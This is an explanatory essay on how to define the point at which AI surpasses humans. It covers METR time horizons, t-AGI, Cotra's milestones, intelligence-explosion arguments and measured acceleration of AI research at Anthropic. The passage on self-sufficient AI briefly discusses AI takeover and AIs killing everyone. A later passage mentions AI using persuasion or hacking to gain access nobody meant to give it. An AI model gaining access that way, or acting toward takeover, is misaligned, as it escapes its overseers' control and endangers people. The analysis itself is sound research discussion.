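One of the best-known comparisons between AI and people is METR's *time horizon*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid professionals to do software tasks and recorded how long they took. They then estimated each model's chance of success on a task as

σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the time people take, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The model's time horizon is *h*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For o3 this was about 110 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model itself usually finishes much sooner.

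The professionals averaged about five years' experience but had not seen the projects before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times.

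If METR timed maintainers instead of contractors, a model with a two-hour horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 24 minutes. Horizons double about every seven months, so models would reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later.

Time horizons also depend on smaller choices, such as METR's decision to average only successful attempts. A person who gives up after five hours has still shown that the task can take longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

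A model's time horizon doesn't show when it has reached human level, because people don't always succeed either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes that a model reaches human level when it is at least as reliable as people on tasks of every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* similarly uses the point where the success rates of people and the model cross. If properly motivated people could do twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from the title's figure, about 845,000 years, to 36 minutes. But the estimated date of reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026, because models were improving so quickly.

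### Whether those people may use AI

METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the models. Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which people used AI tools that the rules did not allow. But *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that people could use language models on one group of difficult research tasks. METR rated all these tasks at eight hours and used people's average score as the standard, so any help from AI would have raised the score a model had to match. The WeirdML project compares models with a median AI researcher working without AI, so its horizons aren't directly comparable with METR's.

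Evaluators can at least report which resources they allowed people to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires them to describe these resources, such as internet access or biological design tools.

Researchers can also specify the exact AI model people use. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a model extra training. Some used Claude Fable 5 and others used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The comparison was with a person using Opus 4.6, which is much more precise than "a person with a computer" but will go out of date as people switch to newer models.

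Experts who work without AI may become a poor sample of their profession. A study that requires people to do some tasks without AI is least attractive to those who depend heavily on it. METR (2026) reported in February that its newer study of programmers was probably missing the most active users of AI, mainly because programmers now expected more help from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

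Even when the people and their tools are specified, the result still depends on the test. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, though AI's effect on the economy remained small. On the Remote Labor Index, judges compare an AI system's finished project with one by a paid professional. According to results reproduced by Human Progress, the later and stronger Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on only 16.1% of projects. Both tests compare AI with professionals, so much of the difference must come from the tasks and the marking.

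How machines compare with humans can also depend on whether a task needs judgement or can be marked by a computer. METR included both kinds of task in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

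### Experts with a time limit

Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of measuring AI by human working time. Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a *t-AGI* as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The system has no fixed time limit.

A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as recognising objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or making scientific discoveries. Ngo thought that a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can usually divide longer projects into parts. He compared AGIs with experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at programming means little.

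Ngo also includes the number of people in the comparison. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could do better in any field than all of humanity could in a year.

This notation lets people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived say which AGI they mean. But it gives many arrival dates instead of one, and a time limit doesn't fully specify the human. One commenter pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer some questions about string theory in a second because he had spent years thinking about them. Ngo replied that questions chosen to suit one expert's past work would be an unfair test. The commenter suggested letting Witten choose the question himself, since finding promising questions is part of a scientist's ability.

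Another commenter objected that some things, such as learning to be a surgeon, take people longer than a year. A system that could do every existing job but couldn't learn new ones would still leave work for people.

Long time limits are also hard to test. METR's January 2026 task collection included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). By May, it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. In a separate note for METR (2026), one of the original authors said it was unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, because the AI might be able to replace someone whose manager gives regular feedback or someone who works completely independently.

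The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for machines. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

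### People who could build the machine first

The 8 billion people in Ngo's largest comparison group include everyone who builds AI. Genewein and colleagues define AGI and superintelligence by comparison with people, but note that people become more capable as their technology, schools and textbooks improve. At the extreme, they point out, people could match a superintelligence at any task by inventing and building one and using it to do the task, so nothing could surpass people who were allowed to do this.

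Under the moving-baseline argument, people can use the best existing computer. In this comparison, they could also use one that doesn't exist yet if they had time to build it. Genewein and colleagues consider this clearly against the spirit of their definitions, so they specify the people, tools and time allowed. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps ten or more times faster.

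The group can use its members however it likes, so if one brilliant person would do better alone, the machine has to beat that person. Over the ten years, even 10,000 experts would do 100,000 person-years of work, and the machine would have a year or less to do better.

Genewein and colleagues judge that such a group could not build a superintelligence first. That judgment depends on both the 2010 technology and the ten-year limit. Humanity started with the same technology in 2010, and by 2026 it had built machines that prove famous theorems. With thirty years instead of ten, the experts might build the machine they were competing against.

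The ten-year limit doesn't stop the group from building more specialised machines. If the task were to win at Go, they would probably write a program instead of practising. By 2016, DeepMind had a program that could beat champions, though it used newer chips than the group would have. The comparison is therefore already with a team of humans and computers, and on some tasks the computers might do nearly all the work.

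Nobody can assemble this group, so people can only estimate how well it would do. History provides some evidence. For example, computer scientists spent decades on the 3SUM problem before an AI system produced a proof. But tens of thousands of them never worked on it together, so nobody knows whether the group would have succeeded.

Limiting people to the tools of a fixed year, say 2010, stops the human standard from rising, which is necessary for a definite crossing point. But a lawyer worried about her job in 2035 will have 2035's tools. With them, she could be much better than any lawyer of 2010 and still have plenty to add to a machine that had passed the 2010 standard.

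### Whether people still add anything

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that would suit the lawyer better, which they call *human obsolescence*. Under this definition, a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. The people can use any tools they like, including the system itself. They could propose building a better machine, but this would count in their favour only if the system couldn't have done so equally well without them.

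The team expects this standard to be harder for machines to surpass than the 2010 experts, and possibly much harder, because people may keep improving the results of machines that are already superintelligent by the first definition.

The definition should require that people do not improve the system's results, rather than that the results be virtually identical with and without them. Otherwise it excludes the imaginary doctors, who make a better program's results worse by overruling it. Even with this correction, whether people are obsolete depends on how well they use the system. If the doctors were trained to recognise the program's mistakes and the team then scored higher than the program alone, they would no longer be obsolete, although the program hadn't changed.

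Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposes three thresholds in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, based on what would happen to a whole industry if somebody removed the people or the machines:

- **Adequacy** is the first time that machines could produce anything at all without people.
- **Parity** is the first time that removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people.
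- **Supremacy** is the first time that removing the people would increase output.

Machines haven't reached even adequacy in farming. Cotra thinks that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without people, because machines can't run a farm by themselves. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because what each contributes depends on the other.

Suppose an AI laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with its staff and AI systems together, 60 with the AI alone and 30 with the staff alone. The laboratory has reached adequacy and parity but not supremacy. It also falls short of Cotra's standard for "full automation" of AI research, because dismissing all the technical staff would slow progress by 40%, and her standard requires less than 25%, a figure she calls fairly arbitrary. In 2026 she thought AI research was very close to adequacy, but that the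 moment it got there would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to machines that could barely do it.

### Where the next dollar should go

Another way to date the periods, proposed in a comment under *Cyborg Periods*, is by how a project would best spend its budget, say $1,000. In the human period, it would spend all the money on people. In the cyborg period, it would divide the money between people and AI, and neither share would fall to zero even if its price changed tenfold. In the AI period, it would spend everything on AI, and moving even one dollar to human labour would make the result worse.

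This standard can be easier for machines to meet than the standard of human obsolescence. Suppose a hospital has $100 left for checking scans. It could catch two more mistakes by spending the money on a radiologist's time, or three more by running extra programs. The radiologist can still improve the results, but the hospital would catch fewer mistakes if it spent the money on her instead of the programs.

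If the price of computing then tripled, $100 of computing would catch only one mistake, and the hospital should spend the money on her again. The field could therefore leave the AI period without anyone becoming more or less able. The requirement that people keep a share even after a tenfold price change makes small reversals less likely, but it doesn't rule them out.

The main advantage of the marginal-dollar test is that researchers can get some of the data from real companies. The same comment suggests tracking how much trading firms and advertising agencies spend on AI compared with what they spend on experts. Somebody would still have to decide which spending counts, since a sculptor who uses AI only to write invoices hasn't automated sculpture. Companies also misjudge what works, so their budgets may not show where the next dollar would do the most good.

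### If every human vanished

Cotra has also proposed replacing AGI with a more dramatic milestone. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as AI systems that, together with the machines and buildings they depend on, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The machines would first need to operate robots that repair power stations. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new data centres for the chips. They would also have to find substitutes when materials ran short.

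The milestone depends on how people have used AI as well as on what AI can do. If people still ran the power stations by hand, a very capable AI might lose its electricity before it could build enough robots to take over. Cotra considers this dependence on use an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the work soon after AI can do it. Anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about the future, not just about how to define the milestone.

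She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She also expected a period when nobody could be sure, because robots would be doing most of the work but the importance of a few people would be unclear. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she calls self-sufficiency a "pretty late milestone" and suggests weaker versions, such as asking how many people a given population of AIs would still need.

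Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon stop running. It is a much worse measure of whether machines have surpassed people intellectually. A machine could be better than every scientist and still need someone to replace an electrical transformer. Self-sufficiency also doesn't require intelligence, since bacteria would survive without us.

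### Comparing the tests

| Comparison | Does it give one date? | Can anyone measure it? | Who would find it useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with a time limit | No, there is one for each time limit and group size | Yes for hours, hardly for a year | Someone deciding which tasks to give to AI |
| Experts with 2010 technology | Roughly, if people agree on the tasks | Only by estimating what the group would do | Someone asking how far machines are beyond past human achievement |
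| Human obsolescence | One for each field, and training could reverse it | Yes for short tasks, but small human contributions are easy to miss | Someone asking whether human skill still improves the work |
| Marginal dollar | One for each field, and prices could reverse it | Yes, from trials and partly from budgets | Employers and workers |
| Self-sufficient AI | Roughly, after some years of doubt | Only indirectly, by checking which jobs still need people | Someone worried about an AI takeover |

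Nobody can directly test the two comparisons that come closest to giving a single date. A definition can give a single date only if it covers nearly all tasks or the whole industrial economy, and nobody can run an experiment on that scale. A hospital can measure whether its radiologists still improve a program's readings, but it can't infer from the result whether lawyers still improve a program's work.

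### People who say what they want

One objection to the idea of human obsolescence is that people can never be completely unnecessary, because a result is useful only if somebody wants it. Genewein and colleagues say the definition makes this easy to overlook. Even if nobody could improve a system's thinking, people would still be needed to get results from it that they found worthwhile. The commenter on *Cyborg Periods* agrees that people's preferences and feedback would remain very valuable in the AI period, but leaves open whether a field that still needed them had left the cyborg period.

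People can set a goal without doing any of the work, as a couple does when they commission a house. Researchers could test these two contributions separately. They could assign one customer to a machine that makes suits on its own and a similar customer to a machine working with human tailors, and let each side ask its customer as many questions as it likes. If the suits are equally good, the tailors have added nothing, although neither suit could have been made to fit without a customer.

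Cotra avoids most of the difficulty by applying supremacy to goals that an alien judge could check, such as mining ore or sending something into space. Other goals are harder to separate from the people who hold them. The members of a charity may not know whether they care more about schools or clinics until they have argued about it. A machine could predict what each choice would achieve, and could even predict better than the members which one they would regret. But if the members want to make the choice themselves, a machine that decides for them hasn't done the same task better.

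This leaves people with a permanent role in some decisions, but not necessarily with much work. For example, a machine that makes suits needs customers, but it can serve thousands of them without any tailors.

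## Whether the intelligence explosion argument needs a crossing point

Many people want to know when machines will surpass humans because they expect an intelligence explosion to follow. If an explosion could begin while people were still better at much of the work, the date of the crossing would matter much less.

### Good's inference

Good argued for the explosion in a few lines of his 1965 paper. Step by step, the argument runs:

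1. Somebody builds a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines.
4. It can therefore design a better machine than any person can. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same, and so on.

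Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He left most of step 4 unstated, and its wording here follows *The Singularity* by the philosopher Chalmers (2010).

The argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that excelled at this would start the same sequence even if it wrote terrible poetry, but beating everybody at every other task would not be enough. So the argument needs a machine that excels at AI research, and Good's requirement that it beat humans at every task is much stronger than necessary.

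Step 4 also has a gap. Large teams design advanced AI systems, using computers and now earlier AI systems. A machine could be better than every member of such a team and still be worse than the whole team, just as a machine that scores 3 at both coding and writing beats each lone specialist but loses to a firm that employs both kinds. So a machine that is better than every member might still not be able to design a machine better than itself.

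The gap doesn't protect people much, because the team can use the new machine. If the machine makes the team better at designing machines, the next one will be better or arrive sooner, and will help the team more. This is the feedback Good described, except that the machines may still be worse than the people on the team at many things. So someone who is sure that people with computers will always stay ahead of computers alone could still expect an intelligence explosion.

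### Chalmers's version without a measure of intelligence

Chalmers's first argument uses a single scale. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that human-level AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, unless something prevents machines or people from using their abilities.

The last step depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than at the start.

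Chalmers knew that many people deny that intelligence is a single thing anyone could measure, so he also gave a version that doesn't mention it. This version needs three assumptions:

- There is a *self-amplifying capacity*, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it.
- People can create a system that has more of this capacity than they have.
- Large enough increases in the capacity also bring increases in some other ability that people care about.

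Programming might be such a capacity. Better programmers can write programs that are better at programming, and those programs might also be better at some kinds of reasoning.

This avoids most of the objection that ability has many dimensions. Even if general intelligence doesn't exist, programming ability could still grow explosively. Chalmers doesn't need a sharp boundary either, because his sequence can start with any machine more capable than its creator. He adds that in principle it could start with a system far below human level, as long as that system could improve itself, though it isn't obvious that such systems exist.

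He also allows people to be part of the process. He measures AI+ against present human standards and counts a person with a brain implant or a "technologically extended" mind as AI+ if the combination is intelligent enough. He suspects that such combinations would be only a first stage, because brains are slow and hard to redesign.

But the problem of many dimensions also arises within AI research, which includes choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. A machine may be far ahead of humans at one of these tasks and behind at another. If progress depends mainly on choosing the right experiments, a large improvement in a machine's programming might do little to help it build machines that program even better.

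An explosion in one capacity might also leave others untouched. Machines could become vastly better at programming without becoming any better at making peace. Chalmers replies that a machine needn't have an ability itself as long as it can design something that does. Being good at design probably doesn't make a system happy, for example, but it might help the system create happy ones. He leaves open how strongly these capacities are connected, and thinks an explosion is most likely to fail because people or machines decide not to continue it.

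### Feedback without a threshold

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines take over half of the work and do it almost instantly. The project now takes 50 days, so research is twice as fast. In general, if machines do a share *f* of the work in almost no time, research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − *f*)

The table also shows what happens if machines are only 20 times as fast as people.

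| Share machines do | Speed-up if machines are almost instant | Speed-up if machines are 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8 |
| 100% | no limit | 20 |

Research speeds up smoothly as machines take over a larger share of the work, and nothing special happens at any point below 100%. But if machines do their share almost instantly, automating the last human tasks increases the speed most. In a project that would take humans 100 days, automating the first half of the work saves 50 days and doubles the speed. Going from 90% to 99% saves only nine days but makes research ten times as fast as it was at 90%.

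If machines are only 20 times as fast as people, the last tasks to be automated matter much less. Automating the final 1% of the work raises the overall speed-up from 16.8 times to 20 times, which a laboratory might hardly notice.

The formula alone doesn't produce an explosion, because it only gives the speed of research for a given machine share. For an explosion, faster research also has to raise that share. Suppose halving the remaining human share always takes as much research as people alone could do in two years. The first halving takes two years. Research is then twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the ones after that take six months and three months. The infinite series of halvings takes four years in total.

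Chalmers quotes the same series from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, who later marked the essay obsolete. Yudkowsky started from machines that had already reached human level, whereas the series in this example starts before machines do any of the work.

The result depends heavily on how quickly research gets harder. If each halving takes twice as much research as the one before, every halving takes two years, and research speeds up at a steady exponential rate. If each takes three times as much, the halvings take two years, then three, then four and a half, and there is no explosion. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to reality, and much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is about this question.

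### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks, but researchers change what they do when one task becomes much faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tested this with figures from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff each merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and every project needed a fixed ratio of code to other work, their code output could at most have doubled. So researchers must have found uses for more code than their old projects needed.

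In a common economic model, researchers can partly replace one kind of work with another. If coding is half the job and code output rises eightfold, their total output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps less with the most important code. The true figure could be lower still if much of the new code is padding or barely useful. It could also be higher, since he assumed that AI helped only with code.

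The formula also leaves out computing power. A researcher who can prepare an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run. Kwa cites a rough estimate in which making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes AI research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power.

Machines can also contribute without doing any of the tasks that researchers used to do. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems are plausibly already producing better training data for the next systems. A count of the human tasks machines had taken over wouldn't include that feedback.

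### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind, and he stresses how much growth the hypothesis requires. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

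Curves like this have misled people before. In 1960, researchers fitted one to world population growth, and it predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth had been accelerating for decades, but then it slowed.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down too. One is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving only because companies hired many times more researchers. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would have the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking.

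He also expects bottlenecks. The formula is the same as for automated research: if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Building power stations and chip factories takes time, and machines would have to speed up every slow step to sustain an explosion.

His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because whether improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and one rated 800 points above can expect to score about a hundred times as much. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially when measured by this ratio. Chalmers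 concedes that his own argument has a similar problem, since it would fail on some scales of intelligence and succeed on others.

Thorstad is more persuasive about the proportionality thesis. Chalmers defended it mainly with the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and the ability to design machines differ.

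These are good reasons to doubt that machines will quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people, but weaker reasons to doubt a smaller acceleration. Thorstad grants that the growing difficulty of research may not be a serious obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An advance of that size might take machines past people at most intellectual work, even if the acceleration then stopped.

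### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks to study internal data and interview about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team was not unanimous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

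Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Uncertainty about each model's score gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

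Lewis's objection to such scales is a serious problem here. A scale that only ranks models can't show whether progress has doubled, because that depends on the distances between scores. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up.

The cause is harder still to work out. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It subjectively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Epoch AI separately found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and linked this to the arrival of reasoning models. Progress can therefore speed up because people have found a better kind of model, even if AI contributed little to finding it.

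If METR's estimate is roughly right, progress doubled before machines could do the research alone. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without humans. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

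METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The evidence also comes mainly from tasks that a computer can mark, so we can infer little from it about progress on tasks that need judgement.

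In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. People often misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as METR's earlier experiment with programmers showed, but even a twelvefold speed-up in the employees' work would be consistent with a doubling of the company's progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a much larger speed-up in research labour could only double overall AI progress. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If the search for methods is the only part that speeds up, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure,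 or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up in labour must now be about tenfold.

The estimate Kwa cites gives labour a little more weight and leaves out Cotra's other adjustments. On that estimate, labour would need to speed up only about 3.5 times to make research twice as fast. Nobody has measured this figure directly, so METR's result doesn't show how much of the researchers' work AI has taken over.

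### Anthropic's own threshold

According to Cotra, Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

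In the week that METR published its findings, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra's conclusion is compatible with this but rests on METR's estimate of how much progress had already sped up.

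Nothing changes in a laboratory when the speed-up rises from 1.97 to 2, but a company that wants a rule has to choose some number, and a doubling is easy to remember. The number is useful only if someone can measure progress accurately enough to apply it, and METR's estimates under alternative assumptions fell both above and below 2.

### Which milestones could change the dynamics

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any level of AI ability would bring a sudden change in the world. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), they expect new technology to spread slowly. They also expect AI research itself to face obstacles that more AI wouldn't remove, such as the cost of computing, the need to collect data from people, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas.

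"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes *capability* (how well a system can do set tasks) from *power* (its ability to change its surroundings). Power depends on what people allow the system to do. An AI system might know more medicine than any researcher, but it couldn't replace medical researchers unless people let it run large experiments on patients. On this view, a machine doesn't gain power merely by becoming better than people at something.

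The distinction is less clear for abilities such as persuasion and hacking, because a system could use them to get access that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have strong commercial incentives to keep AI under human oversight, and want regulators to strengthen those incentives where necessary. They acknowledge that self-improvement could bring sudden change, so they support early-warning systems for it. METR's study of Anthropic is close to what they had in mind.

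Toner believes that milestones more specific than AGI could still mark a real change. She asks anyone who predicts a change to name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. Her examples have different consequences:

- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause mass unemployment from which workers never recover.
- Self-sufficient AI could do without people altogether.
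- AI that was conscious, or that mattered morally for some other reason, should change how people treat it.

Fully automated research is the milestone closest to Good's argument. It could matter because, while people still do even 1% of the work, a laboratory that buys more computers has to wait for the same people. Once machines do all the work, the laboratory can add researchers by adding computers. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the feedback to be strongest when research is fully automatic.

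The change could still be small at first. A laboratory might keep people only for tasks they finish quickly, while training runs and experiments cause most of the delay. Dismissing the last researchers would then save very little time, and research would speed up substantially only when the laboratory got more computers or found methods that needed fewer experiments.

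## What surveys, contracts and laws use as the threshold

Survey designers, contract lawyers and legislators have to word a threshold so that other people can tell whether machines have passed it. A useful wording would let two well-informed people agree on the answer and specify which tools the humans may use. Few wordings so far do both.

### Asking researchers for a date

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 AI researchers, asked when *high-level machine intelligence* would arrive. It defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

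The definition requires the machines to work unaided but doesn't say whether the workers may use tools. Suppose a translator charges $200 for a document that a program can translate for $1. If she may use the program, then read literally, the definition implies that it never surpasses her, because she can always submit its translation. If she may not, the program only has to beat a translator without modern software, whom few clients would hire. Someone worried about translators' jobs would do better to ask whether she improves the program's translation enough to justify the other $199.

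The survey also asked about *full automation of labour*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a larger survey from 2023, defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when this is true of every occupation. Respondents had to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

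In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, about 70 years later than the corresponding date for high-level machine intelligence. Researchers in the 2017 survey had also put full automation much later. Yet the two dates ought to be about the same, because jobs are made up of tasks. A surgeon's tasks, for example, include diagnosing patients, operating on them and training junior surgeons. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would stop them from doing the whole job.

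Slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the gap, because the 2023 survey told respondents to consider only what was feasible. They may have pictured short, separate tasks when they read "task", and thought about the difficulty of combining them only when they read "occupation". The survey had also just asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a difficult case in mind.

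Whatever the cause, many researchers probably had no settled idea of the point at which machines surpass workers, and their answers depended on how the question was worded. Their forecast for full automation also moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 a year later. Both surveys came before AI systems started proving famous theorems, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest.

The date also depends on how many tasks machines have to master. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans were then paid to do. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of those tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time. Because the survey covered only the paid tasks of 2018, new jobs can't postpone the date,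 much as limiting people to the tools of 2010 keeps the human standard from rising.

### Replacing the idea with a list of tests

Forecasting sites let people predict whether something will happen by a given date, so somebody eventually has to decide whether it did. Metaculus, the platform that runs the contest between professional forecasters and bots, deals with this by replacing the idea of AGI with a list of tests. Longterm Wiki reproduces criteria from one of its questions. Among other things, the AI has to:

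- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with the machine and with people and try to tell which is which
- control a robot that puts together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from ordinary instructions
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields.

Two people who watched the robot would probably agree about whether it had built the car. The car and exam tests also have fixed pass marks, so nobody has to decide which people to compare the machine with or what tools those people can use.

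But machines can pass such tests without convincing people that AGI has arrived. An earlier Metaculus question required a score of 90% on the Winograd schema challenge, among other tests. In a typical item, the machine must work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Models had passed 90% by 2022, even on harder versions, and leading models did the same on the newer question's exam in 2024. The earlier question also required a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019.

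A machine has to pass every test, so the date depends on the hardest one. That could well be building the model car, since robots still fail at most household tasks. A system could prove famous theorems and still not count as AGI if it couldn't build the car. One success is enough, though, so a robot that built the car once and then failed nine times would pass that test.

The criteria also depend partly on judgement. Metaculus counts a Turing test only if its administrators think the test was well designed. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) argues that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI, and proposes a new one.

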